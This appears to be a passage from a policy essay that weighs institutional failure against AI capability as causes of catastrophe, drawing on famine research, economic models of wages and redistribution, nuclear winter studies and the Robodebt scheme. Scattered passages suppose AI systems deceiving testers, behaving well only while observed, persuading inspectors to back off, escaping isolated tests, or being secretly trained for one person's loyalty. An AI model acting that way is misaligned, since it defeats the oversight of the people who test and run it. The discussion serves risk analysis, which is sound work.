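Slow adoption would give people time to control AI as they put it to use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They recommend audits, monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and automatic shutdowns. They don't expect people to approve every action or AI companies to build perfectly aligned models. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced automatic pauses in trading, which make a market less tightly coupled, in Perrow's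 sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system with badly wrong goals would usually reveal them before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. This argument is less reassuring when a system deliberately behaves well until it has more power. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They may be right, but their argument depends on detection improving at least as quickly as deception, which is partly a question about capability.

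Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to cut safety as an old problem with known solutions. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost, much as the fine does in the example with two developers. Self-driving cars seem to support this view. Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the leader, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But this is a small sample, and they give social media as a counterexample, where harm is hard to trace to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act.

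They see little reason for countries to race to deploy unsafe AI, because the accidents would mostly harm their own people. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to the arms races that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

Critics accept parts of this argument. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI might not be a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't show AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects might be gradual only at first.

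In their reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption would also give little protection from a powerful system that its developer used only internally, a case they don't discuss.

Their answer to attackers is *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their computer systems, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting access to capable models because they think openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay attackers only briefly.

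But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that decades of accumulated procedure and veto points have "hobbled" the American government, and that its efforts to build resilience have been underwhelming. Narayanan is less gloomy in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the original essay, where he writes of preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case that ordinary institutions could prevent many disasters, but their account of the American government gives reason to doubt that those institutions will.

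Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with much of what Kasirzadeh and Bales say. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect limited harm in the earlier table's case of highly capable AI under sound institutions, and Kasirzadeh and Bales explain how those institutions might fail. The two pairs disagree most clearly about how bad the result would be. Narayanan and Kapoor think social and political damage from AI could be extremely serious but is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

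### What would count against the institutional explanation

After any disaster, somebody can find a law that was too weak or an inspector who arrived too late. "Institutional failure" could then explain any disaster, much as Osmani's reading of "entitlement failure" fits every famine. Researchers can guard against this by judging how sound the institutions are before anyone knows the outcome. A catastrophe caused by careful developers under rules that experts had judged strong would then be evidence against the institutional explanation.

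Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a structural explanation of a particular harm fails if one person could have removed most of the risk by acting differently and nobody else would have recreated it. Their account of competition would also look weak if companies with many rivals tested their systems as thoroughly as companies with none.

Perrow's theory implies that complex, tightly coupled systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Long safety records therefore count against it, and researchers at Berkeley found impressive ones on American aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. They credited constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation. But there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so a defender of the theory can always say that a safe system was simpler than it looked.

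Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would be less plausible if societies regained their strength after each disruption. But she allows for temporary recoveries during a long decline, so a few good years would not refute it. She calls for computer simulations and for monitoring that would show when society is approaching a dangerous threshold. Until researchers set such thresholds in advance, it will be hard for any evidence to count against the hypothesis.

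Bales's claim that harms make each other worse could be false. He notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. If his assumptions about the world are false, his model doesn't apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't think persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity is a sufficient test of the latter, because people often give to charity anyway. They also say that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI very rapidly for important tasks, and recommend tracking the speed of adoption.

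But they say that a new breakthrough in capability should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect its effects to be slow anyway. In a footnote to the guide, they make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving AI, and admit that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near this. METR's October 2026 findings about Anthropic make that judgement look much weaker.

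## The case that lost access drives the risk

Under the access explanation, a catastrophe could happen even while AI systems work as intended and the economy grows, because most people would first lose their claim on the economy's output and then their influence over those who run it.

Suppose AI doubles a country's output while the share paid as wages falls from 60 to 10 per cent. The figures are invented.

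| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
| Income from work | 60 | 20 |
| Income from ownership | 40 | 180 |

Output per head has doubled and the country is richer than it has ever been, but income from work has fallen by two-thirds. Families who live on wages have lost most of their entitlement, in Sen's sense.

Labour's share alone doesn't show whether workers are poor. If output had grown to 600, a share of 10 per cent would have kept their income at 60. They could also buy as much as before if the things they need now cost a third of the old price. Or the government could transfer 40 from the owners to the workers, and the owners would still have 140, far more than they started with. Lost access would kill people on a large scale only if growth, cheaper necessities, wider ownership and transfers all failed to make up for the lost wages.

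Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why labour's share of income might fall so far. As long as AI is a tool, it needs people to use it. If it could do every valuable task better than people, the main limit on output would be the supply of computers and robots, and almost all income would go to whoever owned them.

Each person has only one brain but can accumulate and inherit unlimited capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public stock. A shift of income from work to ownership would therefore increase inequality even if nobody bought or sold shares.

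### When wages might not buy food

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all of these tasks. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by displacing workers. Investment in new capital raises wages again by making human labour relatively scarce.

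If human tasks can only get so complex, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse. If enough difficult tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. Wages can also collapse before full automation if automation outpaces investment, then recover once investment catches up. The recovery might come too late for families without savings. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing.

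Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall too low to keep a person alive. The argument uses a standard formula for output, Y:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

L is the number of workers (including AI workers), K is capital, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output one more worker adds, which is aY ÷ L.

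With illustrative values of 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c, the wage falls by 94 per cent if AI multiplies the number of workers by a thousand and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by half, because land is the only input that has not grown. Technology that doubled productivity would offset that fall.

Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years. But innovation must eventually slow as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. In an economy with only human workers, if wages fall too low to live on, people starve, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. AI workers would remove this floor under wages because they need to earn only enough to pay for their energy. Computers might also compete with farms for land and make food more expensive.

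Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett presents these numbers as guesses, and they don't come from the formula.

Some economists reply that people would still have a comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, both sides would gain if people specialised in the work where they were least far behind. Barnett accepts that people could find work this way, but points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any minimum level of wages. Korinek says in a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because human labour was the bottleneck.

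Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result, although labour's share of output also falls to zero in his model. Wages in the model can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace each worker, so they stop growing with the economy. But workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because if they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

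That argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI companies want, as Restrepo acknowledges. He replies that AGI would help to expand these supplies, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. But labourers who own no land would not benefit from higher rents. The result also concerns total wages, so workers with a particular skill could lose a lot when AI takes over the last of their tasks. Restrepo also starts from an economy with no computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers already benefit from capital and so have more to lose.

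### Who owns what stays scarce

AI might make many goods cheap, but not land. Song (2026) asks in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* whether the owners of scarce things would then absorb the gains by charging higher rents.

In Song's model, people consume an automated good, a good in fixed supply (such as land) and a basic resource that they can also turn into the automated good. Let M be the total amount of the basic resource and qX the amount that goes into automated goods. If people value the scarce good and the basic resource equally, the total rent is:

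rent = M − qX

Suppose M is 100 and people spend 60 on automated goods, so the rent is 40. Then suppose AI cuts the price of those goods by 90 per cent.

| How much more people buy | Spending on automated goods | Rent on scarce goods |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 12 | 88 |
| Ten times as much | 60 | 40 |
| Fifteen times as much | 90 | 10 |

Rents rise only if total spending on automated goods falls. Song therefore rejects both the claim that AI must push up rents and the claim that cheap production ends scarcity.

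Who gets land, the scarce good, depends on both money and ownership. If everyone has the same preferences, then once spending on automated goods has settled, the share of land a person gets is the average of their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. Someone with 1 per cent of the purchasing power and no land of their own gets 0.5 per cent of the land. Dividing ownership equally would usually narrow such gaps, but it could widen them if people with little money had owned most of the land.

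Ownership of computer chips might matter less than it seems. The rent that chips earn can fall almost to nothing if they become productive enough, and that rent lasts only while a shortage of computing capacity limits how much people can have. Song's results come from theory and simulations that don't focus on the job market, so they can't show whether workers would have enough purchasing power to begin with.

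### Living on something other than wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because wages are only one source of income. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this answer. Investment income also can't replace the wages of people who have no investments.

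Those people would need transfers, and a richer economy could afford them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups of workers, one that gains from AI and one that AI replaces. Since total output rises, a tax on the first group's wages can leave both groups better off. The necessary tax starts at zero and rises as the replaced workers' wages fall.

Collecting the money could be harder. In the labour-share example, a 30 per cent tax on wages would raise 18 before the change and 6 afterwards, just when far more people needed help. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) suggests relying on consumption taxes instead, which owners pay too. But these could also become inadequate if AI systems used a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the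 paper's model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent a year.

A country without its own AI companies has a worse problem, because the income may go to owners it can't tax. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves. They conclude that only policies that spread the income from computers, robots and other capital would reduce inequality for long. Examples include giving everyone a stake in that capital, or taxing it to pay everyone a basic income.

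Poverty in a country that could afford these payments would be a political failure. Rich countries already have the social security that Sen credited with preventing famine, so anyone who argues that lost access drives the risk must explain why these countries would let it lapse.

### Jobs so far

The job market has not yet changed on anything like this scale. In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues described AI's economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they blame slow adoption. They also cite Minniti and colleagues, who found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions.

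A fall in labour's share of income isn't necessarily caused by AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that labour's share in America had fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression before businesses widely adopted AI. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks fears for the tax base are overstated and advises governments not to redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline.

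Forecasts are much more dramatic than the effects seen so far. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* reported in 2025 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That period has more than three years left. The best AI systems already match professionals on many freelance projects, so the modest effects so far may reflect slow adoption more than the limits of AI. They are weak evidence that wages are safe, but they don't support the idea that a collapse has begun.

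### When nobody needs the people

Even generous payments would leave people dependent on the payer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture lasts only if people pass it on. This gives ordinary people some influence even where elections work badly.

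As AI takes over these roles, that influence shrinks without anyone planning it. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to fear a strike. Automated security forces might fire on a crowd when human soldiers would have refused. These losses also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to get laws passed that give AI a larger role.

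Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are now but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer reliably meet their own needs, and millions could die. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody, but it would still be a catastrophe if people permanently lost control of the future to AI systems.

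In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called a similar danger the "intelligence curse". They compare AI with oil. A government funded by oil doesn't need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to educate people or listen to them. AI could give governments and companies a similar source of income.

The evidence for this "resource curse" is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that, among 113 countries, those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used records going back to 1800 to compare each country before and after it came to rely on oil or minerals, and found no general tendency towards dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did harm democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken over oil industries from foreign companies.

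If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on who receives the money. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests strong democracies could survive an AI windfall too. But oil states still need people to serve as soldiers, officials and engineers, and sufficiently capable AI could replace them all.

Carvalho makes a similar argument from European history. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, elites shared wealth and power partly because unrest threatened their safety and factories, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots did the work and suppressed dissent, Carvalho argues, elites would have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income.

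He illustrates this with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and hire cooks and cleaners, and the government taxes these transactions. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its house, it would need no customers or employees, and the government would have no transactions to tax.

Carvalho fears that a few AI companies could dominate much of the world economy and turn their wealth into political power. But he treats this as separate from the danger that elites stop needing workers, which could happen even if many companies sold AI cheaply. He presents the whole scenario as a worst case rather than a forecast.

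The treatment of pensioners is a reason to doubt this argument. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote, their families care about them, and workers expect to retire. Economic usefulness is clearly not the only source of political power. But voting might not give people the same power if nearly everybody were in the pensioners' position and a small group controlled both the income and the police.

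Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as each loss of influence leads to another. Jedlička expects people to notice, organise and fight over AI, perhaps even before it can do what they fear. Past conflicts over technology make this plausible. But a strike is effective only while employers still need the strikers, so opposition could prevent gradual disempowerment if it came early, but might be powerless if people waited until they had lost their jobs.

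### Seizing power quickly

A small group could also use AI to take power in days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined such AI-enabled coups in 2025. Coup leaders have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. AI systems could do the same work without that risk.

A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and those models could end up running another country's army. Or a small group might have sole use of AI systems far better than any others at hacking, military strategy and weapons design.

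In each case, as in gradual disempowerment, people lose power because those who want it no longer need their cooperation. But a coup could happen while most people still had jobs, so a basic income would not prevent it. A coup also differs from the takeover Carlsmith describes, because the AI systems would be doing exactly what somebody wanted. A coup alone would not count as a catastrophe in this report, because a human would still be in control.

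### How capable the AI would have to be

Wages would fall below subsistence across a whole economy only if AI could do nearly all work, including physical work, or if automation far outpaced investment. An AI-enabled coup also requires AI that is very capable, at least at the jobs soldiers and officials do now. To that extent, the access explanation depends on capability growth.

Once AI can do nearly all work, further progress makes transfers more affordable but leaves people with less power to demand them. Two countries with the same AI systems could have very different outcomes if only one of them taxed the systems' owners. Chin describes a path from AI capability to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't afford to survive. For Chin, much of the work of preventing harm comes later on this path, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

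Much weaker AI could be enough to ruin one group. If it took over an industry that employed millions of people in a country without social security, those workers could lose their income even as the world economy grew. Bengal's fishermen and barbers lost theirs in a similar way when their customers stopped paying for their goods and services. A million people could die only if the government and everyone else also failed to help them.

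Political control may require even less. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and co-authors, which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. China has since exported the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

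## How far the famine evidence carries over to AI

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from famine to AI runs like this:

1. Food per head was often a poor guide to famine. Whether people starved also depended on who could get food, who governed them, and whether those in charge had to answer for the result.
2. The ability of the best AI systems resembles food per head in the ways that made food per head misleading.
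3. If two measures are alike in those ways and one of them misled people, the other probably will too.
4. So the ability of the best AI systems is probably a poor guide to AI catastrophe, and the state of institutions is a better one.

Only the first premise comes from famine research, which supports it fairly well, although the size of the harvest also mattered in Bengal and Ukraine. The third premise is one that any argument by analogy assumes, and most of the doubt is about the second.

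### More food protects people, but more capability may not

AI capability can do good, but unlike food it is also a hazard, and its growth can do harm.

Officials felt safe when food per head was high, but Sen showed that people could still starve. With AI, people feel safe when capability is low, so the matching lesson is that weak AI systems don't guarantee safety. This doesn't mean that very capable systems would be safe under good institutions, just as Sen's book doesn't show that people can live without food.

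The famine evidence therefore bears mainly on the earlier table's invented score for the harm that weak systems would do under failed institutions. It helps much less in estimating the harm that very capable systems would do under sound institutions, which is what worries Carlsmith and Bostrom.

Someone could repair the analogy by comparing capability to drought instead of food, since a worse drought is more dangerous. The famine record then looks encouraging, because better transport helped to make drought in northern China far less deadly by the 1920s. But the droughts stayed about the same while the railways improved, whereas AI capability is growing quickly, so institutions would have to improve just to keep the danger where it is.

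The access explanation needs the least change to apply to AI, because in it AI is a source of output, which is an economic good, as food is. A family that lost its wages to a machine would starve because it could not afford food, as labourers' families did in Bengal.

### Grain does not make plans

If the power-seeking argument is right, an AI system might persuade an inspector to leave it alone, which a warehouse of grain can't do, and the second premise would fail. Food per head was misleading partly because the same amount of food could exist under good or bad institutions, whereas AI capability could itself make good institutions fail.

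This would take what Sienicki and Sienicki call "strategic competence", the ability to anticipate what other people and systems will do and to change plans when the first attempt fails. An ability to respond to events would not be enough. As they point out, a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room by following a fixed rule. A system could be excellent at technical problems with little strategic competence. It could also cause a disaster without it, through a simple error with large consequences.

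The actors who make plans in a famine are governments and armies, so a power-seeking AI system is more like the official who takes the grain than like the grain itself. On this comparison the famine record is alarming, because Soviet officials were good at collecting grain, and this made the famine in Ukraine worse.

A government that starved its peasants had a reason to stop, because it needed people to bring in the next harvest. An AI system that could do all the work itself would not have this reason.

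### Famines leave survivors

De Waal and Bell's count includes 68 famines since 1870, and people have learned from them. Bengal, for example, had a Famine Code because officials had studied earlier famines. Nobody could learn from human extinction or record it afterward, so the lack of past extinctions is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

This difference matters most for a permanent loss of control, which the survivors could not correct. It matters less for a catastrophe that kills a million people, because billions of people would still be alive to change the rules.

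Imagining a bigger famine is not enough to explain extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live all over the world in different circumstances and some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. That explanation has to show why everyone would fail to adapt.

### The narrow range of the famine record

Another objection is statistical and applies even if AI systems never make plans of their own. It extends Lewontin's point that an analysis of causes describes only the cases in the sample.

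Suppose that the death rate in a famine depends on the percentage of food lost and on the quality of institutions, and that these two vary independently. Let *b* be the number of extra deaths per 1,000 people for each percentage point of food lost. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the food losses, a measure of how much they vary from case to case, and let *t* be the standard deviation in death rates that comes from institutions. The share of the variation in death rates that food explains is:

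share = (b × s)² ÷ [(b × s)² + t²]

In this invented example, each percentage point of lost food always kills two people per 1,000, and *t* is always 20.

| | Narrow record | Wide record |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of food losses (*s*) | 2 points | 30 points |
| Effect of food losses on death rates (*b × s*) | 4 | 60 |
| Share of variation that food explains | 4% | 90% |

Losing food is equally deadly in both records. A researcher with the narrow one would still conclude that institutions explain almost everything.

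The historical record covers only a narrow range of global food shortfalls. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues note in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* that, in the past century, world food production has never fallen more than a few per cent short of expectations and has stayed well above what people need to survive.

Single regions have lost far more. Ukraine's harvest in 1932 was 61 per cent smaller than in 1930. But in Ukraine, as in China and Bengal, somebody could have sent food from elsewhere, so famine researchers have always been able to ask why help didn't come. If food ran short everywhere at once, there might be no food to send.

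A narrow record can also hide a threshold. Most people can survive on 5 per cent less food, but not on 90 per cent less. Someone who measured the effect of small losses perfectly and extrapolated in a straight line to large ones would miss the point at which everybody starts to starve.

Besides having gaps, the record of harm from AI has the same weakness, because all of it comes from systems that couldn't take over a country. Neither this record nor the famine record can rule out that capability will explain most of the harm from future systems.

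### Nuclear winter as a test

Research on nuclear winter gives the clearest view of what lies outside the famine record. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. The soot could block sunlight and cool the whole world for years. No war has done this, so the evidence comes from computer models.

The size of the loss matters because losing more than about a third of the world's food would leave too little for everyone, even if it were shared equally. In 2010 the world had about 2,855 calories per person per day, and a person needs roughly 1,900.

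| Food lost | Calories per person | If everyone gets an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,284 | Everyone can survive |
| 90% | 286 | Everyone starves |

Sharing could feed everyone as long as less than about a third of food was lost. After a 20 per cent loss, it would be enough if people wasted slightly less food than they did in 2010. After a 90 per cent loss, the remaining food would keep about 15 per cent of people alive if they got full rations and everyone else got nothing, so equal shares would kill the most people.

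In 2022, Lili Xia and co-authors modelled nuclear wars of six sizes. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and would use up their stores in the first year. The figures below are for the second year. For these, they also assumed that people would eat half of the grain previously fed to animals, and that each country would share its own food in the way that keeps the most people alive.

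| Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | Change in the world's food | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States and its allies. The model's population is 6.7 billion.

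In the smallest war, people would have more food in total than before, because they would eat animal feed. Yet 255 million would have none, because their countries couldn't grow enough and could no longer import it. Even in the war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot, the world would have about 2,050 calories per person, which is enough for everyone if none is wasted. Two billion people would starve because the food was in other countries, and both famines would fit Sen's account.

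The largest war, by contrast, leaves about 650 calories per person, enough to feed only a third of the population however people share the food. Total supply sets a limit here, and no one could have worked out that limit from the famine record.

Later modelling of corn alone gives similar results. PreventionWeb reports that a regional war could reduce the world's annual corn harvest by 7 per cent, and a global war could reduce it by up to 80 per cent.

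### How much preparation could change

The limit may depend on how people respond. Rivers and colleagues assumed the same 150 million tonnes of soot and calculated what share of the world's minimum calorie needs different measures would meet in the worst month.

| Response | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| No other measures | 15% | – |
| Less waste, rationing, and people fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
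| The same measures plus resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

"Resilient foods" are foods that people could produce in the cold and dark. They include seaweed, hardy crops moved to the tropics, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. In the model, all of these foods together with continued trade would provide enough for everybody after a disaster that would otherwise leave most people with no food.

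*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) goes further and asks whether the United States could feed itself with no farming at all. It concludes that this seems feasible with some warning, although factory-made protein would not provide complete nutrition. The United States is probably among the best-placed countries, so the result may not hold for many others.

Rivers and colleagues describe their results as a best case. They leave out wrecked power grids, continued fighting and economic collapse. Building the seaweed farms would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what the world made in 2016. They also expect the plan to require $30 million to $300 million of research and trial projects before the disaster.

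The assumption that trade continues may be the least realistic. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled a war that produced 37 million tonnes of soot and found that most countries would lose between half and all of their imports of staple crops. The losses may be larger, because the model cuts each country's exports only in proportion to its harvest. Governments often ban exports when they fear shortages at home, as several did in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022, when the shortages were tiny by comparison.

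*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026) argues that the main obstacles to feeding people would probably be cooperation, trade, inequality and coordination rather than physical limits. This is close to an institutional explanation of a disaster that seems to be about supply. But the paper is not independent of the 109 per cent estimate, because Jehn wrote it with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops plans for resilient foods and employs most of the researchers behind that estimate.

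Scientists also disagree about whether enough soot would reach the stratosphere. According to Jehn, estimates of how well modern cities would burn vary so widely that nuclear winter would be impossible at one end of the range and certain at the other. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that university scientists tend to expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute. It reviewed existing research without doing new modelling, and warned that uncertainty builds up at every step from the weapons to the effects on society.

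The arithmetic of sharing holds whatever the answer is, because it would apply equally to an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption. A shock can be too large for any fair distribution to fix, so the famine record gives no reason to assume that good institutions can cope with AI systems however capable they are. People can raise the limit on what they can withstand by preparing, but most of that work has to happen before the shock. Research on food can't establish whether AI has a similar limit, or how close it is.

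Nuclear winter is also an example of a shock that can damage the institutions meant to deal with it. The plan for feeding everyone would require governments to cooperate more closely after a nuclear war than they did when the price of rice rose. The shock itself would begin with a political decision to start the war.

### What survives the differences

The analogy can't support the conclusion that capability is a poor guide to catastrophe. Three narrower lessons do carry over, each with a condition.

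An average can hide the people who are most exposed, whether it measures a good or a hazard. After the largest war in Xia's model, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, while Australia could still feed its own population because its wheat would survive. AI safeguards can be just as uneven. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a single overall score could hide a serious weakness in one safeguard behind improvements in others. If nine companies protect their models well and a tenth doesn't, the average looks good, but a thief needs to steal only the tenth company's model. This is a reason to distrust safety averages more than measurements of the most capable model.

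The same shock can also have very different results under different rules. The Second World War disrupted Britain's food imports, but Rivers and colleagues note that rationing gave the poorest Britons better access to food than before the war. The same war cabinet refused to divert ships to Bengal. Two copies of the same AI model can likewise have very different effects if one runs in an isolated test and the other can spend money and send messages. This holds only while somebody can enforce the rules, because the copies would no longer differ if the isolated one could escape its restrictions.

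People in charge may suppress bad news when it would harm their interests. Chinese officials hid poor harvests, and an AI company could hide a failed safety test. Nuclear winter research may have suffered from such suppression too. Jehn reports some signs that governments or institutions actively discouraged the work, and says that outsiders can't easily get the data and code behind a sceptical study from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. A sufficiently capable AI system might also behave well only while people were testing it, a problem that famine researchers never faced.

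### Conquest and other comparisons

Writers on AI risk more often compare AI to a stronger society that conquers a weaker one. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with a few hundred Spaniards, and the empire never recovered. Conquest fits the fear of losing control better than famine does, because the stronger side makes plans and the losers get no second chance.

But the comparison assumes that AI systems would have aims of their own and act together against people, which is much of what it is supposed to show. The conquests also depended on weaknesses in the societies that lost. Pizarro took advantage of a civil war and an epidemic, and Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of peoples who resented their rule. Superior weapons might not have been enough against a united and healthy empire, so these cases don't clearly favour capability over institutions.

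The famine catalogue omits harvest failures that killed few people, just as a list of famous conquests omits invasions that failed. Researchers such as Meng and Markevich have partly filled the gap for famines by comparing places where many people died with places where few did. A similar comparison of successful and failed invasions would strengthen the conquest argument.

The British East India Company is a better comparison for a gradual loss of control. It began as a trading business and came to collect taxes, make laws and command an army across much of India, with no single moment at which it took over. The British government replaced it as ruler in 1858 but didn't give power back to the people the company had ruled.

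## Whether recorded harm follows capability or accountability

Automated systems have already harmed large numbers of people, though never on the scale of a catastrophe. If capability growth mainly explains these harms too, weak systems should do little damage, and new kinds of damage should appear as AI gains new abilities. If institutional failure mainly explains them, even simple software should do a lot of damage where the people it hurts can't hold anyone accountable. That damage should continue while officials ignore warnings and end when someone forces them to stop, whether or not the software has improved.

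The record could easily include some harms that followed changes in capability and others that followed changes in accountability, so finding one of each does little to show which explanation is better. The most useful cases are those in which only one of the two changed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services built the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpaid since 2010. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared this average with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the department treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded money back.

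Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. These figures are invented. The average over 26 fortnights is:

(13 × $2,000 + 13 × $0) ÷ 26 = $1,000

The student now appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the department would demand $500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $6,500, even though the student owes nothing.

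Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a wider count of more than 500,000 victims.

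Officials had plenty of warning about Robodebt. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Royal Commission heard evidence of officials ignoring serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, says the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous cases in which tribunals struck down the use of averaging. A tribunal decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department could keep sending the same letters to everyone else.

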